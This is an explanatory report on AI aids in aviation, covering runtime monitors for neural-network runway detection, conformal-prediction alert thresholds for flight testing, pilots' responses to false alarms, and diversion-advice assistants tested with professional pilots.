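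Sound is an alternative when a pilot's eyes are busy. In *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, by Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), four professional pilots worked with an assistant that carried out an engine shutdown checklist. They disliked its spoken commentary, mainly because it could mask other sounds and delay critical tasks. Touch may be more promising. In an earlier test with 24 pilots, the icing researchers used vibration to indicate the onset, location and severity of ice, and Bragg and colleagues judged the results encouraging.

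There is still little evidence from pilots using current AI. The German Aerospace Centre tested a digital assistant with 21 commercial pilots in late 2025, partly to learn how much information pilots need about the AI to trust it. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that each pilot flew three situations with and without the assistant while researchers tracked their eye movements, and that the team was still evaluating the data. For fighter aircraft, *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) presents the benefit of communicating uncertainty as a hypothesis to test, and recommends measuring when pilots intervene and how well they recover from system errors.

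An experiment with a simulated drone shows why researchers should directly measure how people respond to a reliability indicator. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants chose whether to inspect roads for potholes themselves or leave the job to the drone. When the weather turned bad, the picture and sound made the change obvious, and the indicator fell sharply. Participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the drone, although they could have done better themselves. Other groups also received a prompt when they seemed to trust the drone too much. They became better at telling potholes from undamaged road, but the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

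A prompt like this means the pilot doesn't have to watch a confidence level all the time, but a designer has to decide how far confidence must fall before the prompt appears. Prompting after a small fall will cause more false alarms, while waiting for a large one will miss more real failures.

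## Runway recognition during landing: how software monitors detect a failing neural network

A camera system that finds the runway must balance missed runways against false alarms in every image. EASA's 2024 concept paper examines one such system, designed by Daedalean. The system guides light aircraft to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility, and its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. The pilot selects a runway, and during the final descent the display shows how far the aircraft is from the glide path, much as an instrument landing system does.

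EASA classifies the system as Level 1 but expects that it could contribute to failures rated "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, and to worse ones if it were connected to an autopilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) already considers design assurance level A, the strictest level, which applies where a failure could be catastrophic.

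### From an image to a position

The software works in stages, and errors in one stage carry into the next. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that starts with a small crop of the camera image, 224 by 224 pixels, containing the runway. For each of the four runway corners, a neural network produces a heat map in which high values mark likely locations. The software converts these values into weights that add up to one and estimates the corner's position as the weighted average of all the locations.

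The average position in a heat map can fall between pixels, so the result can be very precise. The best of three networks had a mean error of 0.5 pixels. But if a heat map has two equally strong peaks, for example at 50 and 90 pixels from the left edge, the average is 70, where there may be no corner.

The network also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate to estimate its likely error. Training penalises standard deviations that are too small or too large for the actual error.

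The corners have known coordinates on the ground, so the software searches for the camera position and orientation that would put them at the marked pixels. It solves for six unknowns, three for position and three for roll, pitch and heading. Daedalean's design then smooths the position over successive images and calculates the deviation from the glide path.

From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image. At that distance, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026).

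Bad conditions mostly cause errors when the network marks the runway's corners. Haze tends to hide the far end of the runway first, so the network has to guess the two far corners while the near ones stay clear. Low sun can wash out part of the image. An unfamiliar runway may have markings, surroundings or a slope that the training images lacked. Dirt on the lens stays in the same part of every image, so it can pull a corner the same way each time. A misaligned camera causes errors later, when the software converts pixels into directions. The network may mark every corner correctly, but every direction is wrong by the same amount.

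### What each kind of monitor checks

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a runway detector and compared them.

The researchers' operational design domain (ODD) monitor takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and checks them against an approach cone. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify written rules like these as they would conventional software. But the monitor can check only what the sensors measure. The ODD also required clear daylight without fog or rain, and the researchers had no weather data to check this. A real aircraft would have a similar problem if there were fog between it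 and the runway.

An out-of-distribution monitor compares the image with the training images. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. They fitted a curve to the spread of each property and set cut-offs at the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. In flight, the monitor would reject any image with a property beyond its cut-offs. Because it runs before the detector, it may reject images that the detector could have processed correctly. It also doesn't check what the image shows, so a picture of a motorway could pass if all four properties were within the cut-offs.

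Other monitors use values from inside the network. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the last layer for training images that the detector got right, grouped similar values and stored the range of each group. The monitor rejects an output whose values fall outside these ranges. Valentin and colleagues (2026) broke down a network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway edges, threshold markings or the horizon. Their monitor rejects an image by default, and each relevant pattern it finds can only count towards acceptance. The monitor can therefore report which features were missing, unlike a general measure of how unusual an image is.

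A monitor can also reject outputs with high uncertainty, such as a large predicted standard deviation. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to give the uncertainty a statistical guarantee. The developer runs the detector on images where the runway's position is known, measures how much larger its boxes must be to contain the runway at a chosen rate, such as 95%, and adds that margin to every new box. The guarantee holds on average for images like those used to set the margin, so it does not cover types of weather missing from them. Predicted standard deviations have the same weakness.

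Consistency monitors check the output for contradictions. At 140 knots an aircraft covers 72 metres a second, or 2.4 metres between images at 30 images a second. If the estimated position jumps 50 metres from one image to the next, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. This check catches flicker but misses a system that consistently marks a taxiway as the runway. Checking the points within a single image against each other can catch some of these steady errors.

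### The test adapted from satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver has four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. Four satellites are enough to calculate a position but not to check it. With five or more, the signals can be inconsistent with each other, and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM) uses the inconsistency to detect a bad signal. Valentin and colleagues adapted RAIM to runway corners in their 2025 paper. Each corner supplies a horizontal and a vertical measurement, so four corners give eight measurements for six unknowns, two more than necessary.

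The software finds the position and orientation that fit the marked corners best. It then calculates where the corners would appear from there. For each corner *k*, the difference between the marked and the calculated location is Δxₖ pixels horizontally and Δyₖ vertically. These differences are the residuals. The software divides each one by its predicted standard deviation, σ, and adds up the squares:

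S = Σₖ [(Δxₖ / σₓ,ₖ)² + (Δyₖ / σᵧ,ₖ)²]

If the errors have the predicted spread, S follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, so the chance of a false alarm at a threshold *t* is e^(−t/2). The acceptable rate of false alarms determines the threshold, as Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*. Their simulations used a rate of one in 100,000, which gives a threshold of about 23.

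Suppose the squared residuals add up to 36. If every standard deviation is 1 pixel, S is 36 and the monitor rejects the image. If the network had given 2 pixels for each, S would be 9 and the image would pass. Standard deviations that are too small therefore cause false alarms, and ones that are too large let faults through. The network in the 2025 paper was slightly overconfident. Its standard deviations needed to be about 20% larger to match the errors on the validation images.

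To see whether the test could detect a real kind of mistake, the researchers took the network's output for a validation set of 1,261 images and moved the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true location, as they had seen the network do. No aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, so S rises. The altered cases are clearly separate from the normal ones in their plot. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no detection rate, and the researchers added the same large error every time.

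### Errors that pass the test

The test detects only disagreement between the corners. If the marks all move as they would if the aircraft were somewhere else, the software calculates that wrong position and S stays small. When errors are perfectly correlated across the corners, the fault can be impossible to detect. Distance estimates are especially vulnerable because, from straight ahead, moving along the approach and pitching the nose slightly change the image in nearly the same way, so the software can mistake one for the other.

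The wrong parallel runway can also pass the monitor's check. If the network marks all four of its corners, and it has the same length and width as the correct runway, the marks agree with each other. This hazard is common at large airports. About 64% of the images that Valentin and colleagues used in 2026 came from airports with parallel runways, and they had to paint a coloured square in the corner of such images to tell the network whether to find the left, right or centre one.

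With only four corners, the test reliably detects a fault in one corner but not in two. If one corner is faulty, the other three supply six measurements, just enough for the six unknowns. If two are faulty, the other two supply only four measurements, which many different positions fit. The 184-metre error moved two corners and still left a noticeable residual, but other errors in the same two corners would leave none.

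Bruvik and colleagues therefore also calculate a protection level, a limit on how large the position error could be after an image has passed the test. It combines a margin for ordinary noise with the largest error that a faulty corner could cause while still having a realistic chance of passing. The system compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error tolerable for the operation, and withdraws its output if the protection level is higher.

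A monitor has to act on the protection level, which describes a near-worst-case position error rather than a typical one. For a simulated runway 3 kilometres long, with 1 pixel of noise in each coordinate, the protection level for distance along the approach was more than 700 metres when the aircraft was 2 kilometres away. The sideways and vertical protection levels were between 24 and 52 metres, still far too large for an aircraft 60 metres above the ground.

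Two changes greatly reduced the levels. When other sensors supplied the aircraft's attitude, the levels at 2 kilometres fell to below 140 metres along the approach, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. Adding points along the runway edges reduced the level for distance at 1 kilometre from more than 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20.

All these figures are based on an assumed one in 10,000 chance that any given point is faulty. Bruvik and colleagues had to assume a rate because no one has measured fault rates for such networks, whereas satellite operators have years of records.

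### How many errors the monitors caught

Dario and colleagues do report rates. They trained a small detector, which draws a box around the runway, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An output counted as right only if the box closely matched the true one (the area they shared had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together). By this strict standard the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Per 1,000 images, the monitors performed as follows:

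| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught (of 202) | Right outputs rejected (of 798) |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 46 | 159 |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 150 |
| Internal values | 40 | 66 |
| All three together | 97 | 311 |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but partly by rejecting a lot of images. Of the 592 outputs they accepted, 105 were wrong, so the error rate among the outputs a pilot would have received fell only from 20% to 18%.

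The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors caught only slightly more errors than random rejection would have. The ODD monitor rejected 205 images and caught 46 errors, while a random choice of 205 would have included about 41. The out-of-distribution monitor caught 41 errors, compared with 39 expected by chance. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance, catching 40 errors compared with an expected 21.

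This measure is harsh on an ODD monitor, whose job is to keep the system within its approved conditions. When the monitor rejects a correct answer outside those conditions, the rejection counts as wrongful, even though the pilot was not supposed to use the system there. But an aid that switches itself off so often is not much use, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

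They then degraded the images in five ways. These are the results per 1,000 images at medium severity:

| Degradation | Wrong outputs | Out-of-distribution monitor: errors caught / right outputs rejected | Internal values: errors caught / right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 451 | 446 / 537 | 128 / 90 |
| Defocus blur | 421 | 421 / 579 | 94 / 116 |
| Fog | 261 | 199 / 587 | 57 / 86 |
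| Frosted blur | 386 | 60 / 134 | 62 / 108 |
| Random noise | 600 | 600 / 400 | 37 / 146 |

The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error in the defocused and noisy images because it rejected all of those images. In fog it rejected 786 of 1,000 images, although the detector was still right on 739. These rejections may be acceptable, since fog was outside the operational design domain (ODD).

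The frosted blur is more worrying because it is probably the closest of the five to a smeared lens. It nearly doubled the number of errors, but the out-of-distribution monitor caught only 60 of the 386, fewer than rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught. Adding the monitor of internal values raised the total to only 112. A likely reason is that this blur barely changes overall brightness and colour.

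The monitor that Valentin and colleagues built in 2026 scored better, but on the easier task of recognising that the runway is missing, rather than that a corner is three pixels out. Its score was 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means it would rate a random image containing the runway higher than a random image containing none of its corners 96% of the time. Half of the test images had an average corner error below about 1.9 pixels, but the mean error was 4.4, so a minority of images had much larger errors. The researchers did not test whether the monitor would have caught those.

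Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators and satellite pictures. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes an enlarged public set of runway images, notes a shortage of open data sets with real aerial images. The labels in the set show whether each image lies inside the ODD or an extended version of it, so researchers could use the images to test monitors near the ODD's boundary. Researchers would still need real images to learn how monitors perform with insects on the lens or sun on a wet runway.

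### What the pilot sees and can check

When Daedalean's system detects out-of-distribution input or high uncertainty, it disables its outputs. Each output also has a validity flag, and the design includes a function to signal that the pilot should abandon the landing. To the pilot, a rejected input should look much like the loss of an instrument landing signal, because guidance disappears or is flagged as invalid.

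The rejection would be more useful to the pilot if it came with a reason. If the aircraft has left the approach cone, the pilot may get the guidance back by returning to the centreline. If the image is too bright, the pilot can expect the problem to last as long as the sun is ahead.

The monitors in these experiments check each image separately, so guidance that disappeared whenever an image was rejected would blink on and off. A designer would probably wait for several rejections in a row before removing it. At 30 images a second, waiting for 60 images takes two seconds, during which the display may show a position carried forward from earlier images.

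The monitors also missed many errors, so the pilot needs ways to check guidance that appears normal. Daedalean's prototype display shows a zoomed-in view of the runway with the detected corners marked. EASA calls this a powerful explanation, because the guidance will be accurate if the corners are precisely placed. A pilot could see that the far corners were marked well short of the end of the runway. But an error of two or three pixels would be hard to see in a small picture, and a close-up of the wrong parallel runway would still show four precisely placed corners.

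The view through the windscreen is a better check against choosing the wrong runway. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that pilots learn early to judge their distance and approach path from the runway's apparent size and shape. Like the network, pilots rely on familiar examples. An unusually narrow runway makes them feel higher than they are, so an unfamiliar runway can mislead both the pilot and the network on the same approach. Many runways have lights beside them that show red when the aircraft is low and white when it is high, regardless of the runway's shape.

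The altimeter can expose an error in the system's distance estimate. On a three-degree path, an aircraft should be about 320 feet higher for every nautical mile from touchdown. If the estimate is wrong by 400 metres, the aircraft's height will differ from the expected height by about 70 feet.

A satellite position or an instrument landing system offers a more direct check on the network's outputs. EASA suggests comparing the outputs with both to identify discrepancies worth recording for later safety analysis, and the same comparison could alert the crew in flight. However, one of the main reasons to develop camera guidance is to provide a substitute when satellite navigation is degraded or unavailable, so the pilot would lose this check when the camera was most needed.

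### Dividing 24 seconds

An aircraft at 140 knots on a three-degree path descends about 12.4 feet a second, so it takes about 24 seconds to go from 500 to 200 feet above the runway. On a standard instrument approach, 200 feet is typically the lowest height at which the crew can decide whether to land. Suppose the system begins to fail at 500 feet and the crew wants to have stopped the descent by 200. The time might divide as follows, though the durations are only illustrative:

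| Step | Time | Height at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor confirms the fault and displays an alert | 2 s | 475 ft |
| A pilot notices the alert and understands it | 4 s | 425 ft |
| The crew checks the guidance against other sources | 8 s | 325 ft |
| The crew decides to go around | 4 s | 280 ft |
| The engines gain power and the aircraft stops descending | 6 s | Just above 200 ft |

The crew has enough time, provided nothing else delays them. If the same fault began at 300 feet, the aircraft would reach 200 feet eight seconds later. It would take six of those seconds for the alert to appear and the crew to recognise it, leaving too little time for a cross-check.

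Without an alert, even the longer period may be too short. With the autopilot on, the pilots in the Delft simulator took 20 seconds on average to notice an engine losing power, although that fault developed slowly. A crew that took as long to notice bad runway guidance would be at about 250 feet by the time it could start checking.

Pilots of the light aircraft in EASA's example have more time, because descending the same 300 feet at 80 knots takes about 42 seconds. They also fly in good visibility, so they can usually ignore the failed guidance and land by eye. Crews flying fast aircraft in poor visibility have the least time, and they have the most reason to want the aid because they cannot see the runway.

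An airline could set a height below which the crew goes around after any alert, without checking whether it is genuine. The rule on unstable approaches that the Amsterdam crew did not follow is similar. False alerts would then cause unnecessary go-arounds. Nobody can yet estimate how many, because Dario and colleagues counted false alarms per image, and an airline would need to know how many approaches contain a run of false alarms long enough to trigger an alert.

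## A warning for test pilots with a set miss rate

Dario and colleagues built their landing monitors and then counted the errors the monitors missed. A developer can instead set the highest acceptable miss rate first and calculate an alert threshold that meets it. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) did this for test pilots in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, counting misses per manoeuvre rather than per image.

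Nobody knows exactly how a new aircraft will respond to aggressive manoeuvres until test pilots fly them and measure its behaviour. The monitor alerts the pilot to abort when it predicts that the aircraft is about to exceed a safety limit. It doesn't predict the failure of an AI system, but a crew relying on one also needs alerts that rarely miss a fault and leave time to act.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

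The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the method that Zouzou and colleagues used to widen the boxes around runways. Suppose a monitor gives each run of a manoeuvre a risk score, where higher means more dangerous. The developer takes the scores that 99 runs had shortly before they became unsafe, sorts them, and sets the monitor to alert at or above the fifth-lowest.

Now suppose a new run of the same kind becomes unsafe. Nothing distinguishes it from the 99 recorded runs, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the runs are ranked. The monitor misses the new run only if its score is below the fifth-lowest recorded score, which would put it in the bottom five places. The chance of that is at most 5%.

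With *n* recorded unsafe runs and a miss limit of ε, the developer multiplies ε by (*n* + 1) and rounds down to get the rank, counting from the lowest, of the score to use. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the result is zero and the monitor would have to alert every time.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the limit on misses holds however poor the score is. A poor score causes false alarms. If the scores were random numbers, the monitor in the example would still catch 95% of unsafe runs, but it would also alert on about 95% of safe ones. With a good score, false alarms can be rare. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes similar warning systems for car drivers and a robot arm, mostly built using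 about 50 unsafe examples. Many of the set-ups gave false alarms less than 1% of the time.

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the developer might have collected, so any one monitor can do worse. A formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for a monitor's true miss rate. About one monitor in 20 would miss more than 9% of unsafe runs.

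*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a guarantee for the individual predictor. In the example, alerting at or above the second-lowest score would give a 96% chance that this particular monitor misses no more than 5%. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms.

Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. An airline is like that company, because fog that causes the monitor to miss on one aircraft may do the same on every aircraft landing at that airport that morning.

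### The flight-test monitor

All the data came from simulations using a flight model supplied by members of the US Air Force Test Pilot School. For each run, the researchers drew the aircraft's characteristics at random from a known range. The simulated pilot then applied rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity.

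Each monitor learned from 50 unsafe runs and the safe runs that the simulator produced along the way. It works as follows:

1. Every 0.05 seconds, it takes the three latest sets of six measurements, including the sideways acceleration and the positions of the controls.
2. A linear formula predicts the six measurements 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. The monitor finds the most similar unsafe example and the most similar safe one. It squares the distance to each and subtracts the safe figure from the unsafe one.
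4. It alerts if the result is at or below the threshold.

A low score therefore means danger, the reverse of the example with 99 runs. If the nearest unsafe example is 2 units away and the nearest safe one is 5, the score is 2² − 5² = −21. If the distances are swapped, the score is +21.

Developers usually set aside some of their examples to calibrate the threshold, which is wasteful when they have only 50. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that developers can use the same examples twice by scoring each unsafe run against the others. For a 5% limit, the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 scores. A new unsafe run has at most a 2 in 51 chance (about 4%) of scoring above it.

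The same paper proved that the limit applies to a whole run, no matter how many times the monitor checks it. The check at the critical moment already meets the limit, and earlier checks can only add alerts. On a safe run, however, each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

The researchers trained ten monitors and tested them on 500 runs. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit at every setting, and the monitors still gave no warning on most safe runs. They gave fewer false alarms than versions that used recent measurements without predicting ahead.

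A simpler alternative, which scored each run by the size of the predicted sideways acceleration instead of by its similarity to past runs, did better. It used the recorded unsafe runs only to set the alert threshold. Its miss rate slightly exceeded the chosen limit, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to averaging over only ten monitors. If engineers can express the danger as a number, predicting that number seems to work better. Comparison with past runs would be more useful for a danger that software cannot calculate in flight, such as stress on the airframe, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

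### A quarter of a second

The monitor had to alert at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft reached the limit. Pilots most often respond to terrain alerts in about two seconds, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A test pilot waiting for a signal to stop may be faster, but a quarter of a second is barely enough to start moving a foot, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. The rudder inputs last two seconds in total, so the monitor would have to alert before the pilot began them to give two seconds' warning of a failure during them.

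The limit on misses would still hold with a longer warning time, because the developer could calibrate the threshold with scores from earlier in each run. But predictions further ahead are less accurate, so safe and unsafe runs would be harder to tell apart and false alarms would probably increase.

Software can avoid the delay by acting itself. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in September 2024 in which software on a modified F-16 blended the pilot's inputs with those of a backup controller. The software kept the aircraft within its limits in all 14 tests, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. Such a system doesn't need a person to respond quickly, but its errors can also move the aircraft.

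### When new flights differ from the recorded ones

The calculation assumes that a new unsafe run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the recorded ones. This is true in the simulator, where every run comes from the same range of aircraft characteristics, but may not be true of a real aircraft outside that range or a pilot who flies the manoeuvre differently. *When Environments Shift* (2026) makes the same point about vehicles in traffic, where a change in visibility or traffic density can invalidate a guarantee.

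*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper on optimisation software, proves a limit on how much worse the miss rate can get when conditions change. If no event's probability changes by more than ρ between the old and new conditions, the limit on the miss rate rises from ε to ε + ρ.

Suppose a developer uses conformal prediction to calibrate a monitor for a runway finder, with a 5% limit on the miss rate and no snow in the calibration records. If 20% of the faults in service occur on snow-covered runways, ρ is 0.2 and the limit rises to 25%. The monitor might still catch the faults in snow, but the calculation no longer guarantees it. The developer has to know ρ to use the theorem, and can't know it for unforeseen conditions. The guarantee is therefore least useful outside the operational design domain, where the runway finder is most likely to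 fail.

Luo and colleagues suggest collecting new data when conditions change, since the method needs only a few dozen unsafe examples. That is practical in a simulator, but an airline could not wait for 50 real failures on snow before recalibrating its monitor.

### How often an alert is right

A low miss rate does not mean that most alerts are genuine. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of approaches without a fault. In 100,000 approaches with 100 real faults, it gives 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are true. The share depends heavily on how common faults are:

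| Real faults per 100,000 flights | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 800 | 96% |

The last row could describe test flying, if one manoeuvre in five became unsafe. A test pilot would then be right to abort at every alert without thinking. An airline pilot who did the same with the same monitor would usually be abandoning a good approach. For half the alerts to be true with 100 faults, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

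Over 300 approaches, a pilot in the 100-fault case would get about three false alerts and have a one-in-four chance of getting a true one. Many pilots would therefore learn what the alert means only from false alerts. Silence would be much more informative, because only about one silent approach in 20,000 would have a fault.

### How pilots respond to false alarms

Terrain warnings have had a similar record in service. The UK Civil Aviation Authority found that only about one in eight was genuine in 2005–06. The rest were false or nuisance warnings (a nuisance warning is one that the system gives as designed although there is no danger). Crews still responded in good time to all 12 genuine warnings in the flight data, according to Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*.

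Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter. Even if crews were late one time in five, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no late responses in 12. FlightGlobal reports that a study by the Flight Safety Foundation and the International Civil Aviation Organization found that many pilots hesitated unacceptably before reacting to genuine warnings. In an article on its survey about slow responses, the National Business Aviation Association suggests that some crews doubt the warnings while others think they have more time than they do (NBAA). Some pilots also silence the warnings, and this has contributed to accidents, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts*.

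A simulator experiment shows how quickly pilots can stop following false alerts. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) studied how 30 Airbus A320 pilots would respond if someone interfered with their aircraft's systems. In one scenario, a false "pull up" warning sounded at about 500 feet on the approach. Twenty pilots went around and ten landed. On the second approach, when the warning sounded again, only one of the 20 went around, eight landed, and the other 11 had switched the system off.

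In another scenario, the collision-avoidance system repeatedly told pilots to climb or descend away from aircraft that did not exist. All but one pilot obeyed while the instructions were switched on. But 26 of the 30 switched them off, after four or five instructions on average, and 11 of those pilots turned off the traffic warnings too.

The pilots had good reason to ignore the alerts. Most of those who landed despite the first terrain warning had recognised it as false, and the weather was good. Some said that they normally get at most one collision-avoidance instruction a year, so several on one flight were suspicious. The experiment therefore does not show how pilots would respond to three false alerts spread over 300 approaches, but it shows that they may switch a system off altogether and so lose any true alerts later in the flight.

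Luo and colleagues give false alarms a lower priority than misses because an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience. But false alarms can lead pilots to ignore real warnings. As an illustration, if a monitor catches 95 of 100 faults but pilots act on only 80% of its alerts, they respond to 76 faults. If a less sensitive monitor catches 90 and pilots act on 95% of its alerts, they respond to about 86. A developer who sets the miss rate without measuring how pilots respond could therefore choose the worse monitor.

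Some unnecessary alerts occur because the alert threshold doesn't match the separation rules. In testimony to the US Senate, NBAA (2026) said that collision alerts often trigger when aircraft are 600 feet apart, although the rules allow 500. Aligning the two would remove these alerts without making the system miss real conflicts. In other cases, reducing false alarms usually means that more faults trigger no alert, and pilots may notice those faults late. In a third scenario, Smith and colleagues gave the pilots a false glide path that led to the far end of the runway, and no alert sounded. All 30 noticed, but the 26 who went around did so at 930 feet on average, little more than a minute before touchdown. Many said that everything had seemed normal until they could see the lights beside the runway.

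## Diversion advice and language model assistants in the cockpit

Pilots can check runway guidance against the view outside once the runway is in sight. They can't check diversion advice this way, because the diversion airport (an alternative to the planned destination) may be 200 kilometres away when they choose it. They have to judge the airport from data, though they usually have minutes rather than seconds to catch a mistake.

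### How crews choose a diversion airport

Airlines in Germany and elsewhere in Europe widely teach a method called FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). The hyphen marks a pause before the decision. All eight pilots whom Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Resilience Through Appropriation* mentioned FOR-DEC without prompting.

To choose a diversion airport, the crew needs to know the weather at each option, the fuel left on arrival, the length and condition of the runways, and what the aircraft can still do after a failure. If a passenger is ill, the crew also needs to know how far each airport is from a suitable hospital. One pilot said that a crew whose landing gear will not lower has to know whether the fire service could evacuate 180 people. Another described gathering information from small printed slips and charts opened one at a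 time.

When time is short, pilots mostly check whether the first available airport will do. With more time, they compare several and also consider the airline's interests, which can conflict with safety. On Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because it was more convenient for the airline. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

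An assistant can gather this information in one place and compare the airports. Kairos Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI is named after the method. Ryan reports that it was one of ten finalists from 50 submissions to EASA's first "AI Olympics" in September 2026. The company says the system helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, that its reasoning is traceable, and that the pilot still makes the decision. According to the company's brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, it works with the tablets that crews already carry, and the company has validated it in an A350 simulator. The brochure gives no error rates.

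Other developers have reached flight trials. *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, from the German Aerospace Centre (DLR), describes a system that suggested diversions in a light aircraft when a passenger pretended to be ill.

### What pilots wanted from an assistant

The four experienced pilots in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) worried most that an assistant would become a burden when a situation was too complex for it. One asked, "How does it tell how good it is?" Another explained that today's instruments need little interpretation. A pilot can see that the hydraulic pressure is in the green range without working out whether 270 bar is correct. Advice about an airport has no equivalent marking to show the pilot whether it is acceptable.

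In the 2023 interviews, the eight pilots saw two prototypes. One ranked the airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other pointed out possible problems, such as heavy rain, throughout the flight but made no suggestions. Seven pilots said they would use such a tool only if they could rely on it, and they did not want to judge whether it was correct while making a decision. One said that judging it would take more effort than making the decision alone. Yet six said they would double-check the advice.

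One pilot wanted to see how old the data were, and another wanted a link from each suggestion to the raw data behind it. Both requests are reasonable, but a crew can do both checks only if they are quick.

### A recommendation that left out the traffic

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, then tested a working assistant with 32 professional pilots. Each pilot flew three scenarios alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, using one of four versions of the assistant on a tablet. All four versions showed a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and fuel on arrival. The baseline version showed only this table. The second also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third highlighted possible problems in yellow and red from normal flight onwards but recommended nothing. The fourth highlighted possible problems in normal flight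 and recommended airports in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, so the assistant was not an AI system in the sense of learning from data. But the formula had so many criteria that a pilot could not easily see why an airport ranked where it did.

In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but ignored the other Hamburg flights that would also be heading there. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered only what the table showed. They then counted the pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic:

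| Version | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). By the same test, the difference between six pilots with recommendations alone and three with both kinds of help could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.16). *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which applies the results to generative AI, credits the hints with reducing over-reliance, but the numbers are too small to establish that. Its advice to make recommendations easy to verify is sound either way.

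The pilots were in no hurry, and those with recommendations took about as long as those without, so time pressure does not explain the mistake. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. In a real cockpit, a second pilot might have caught the mistake.

The hints could also mislead. They marked a slightly wet runway at Berlin in red, and many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they agreed that the braking conditions were fine. Pilots with the baseline version dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it.

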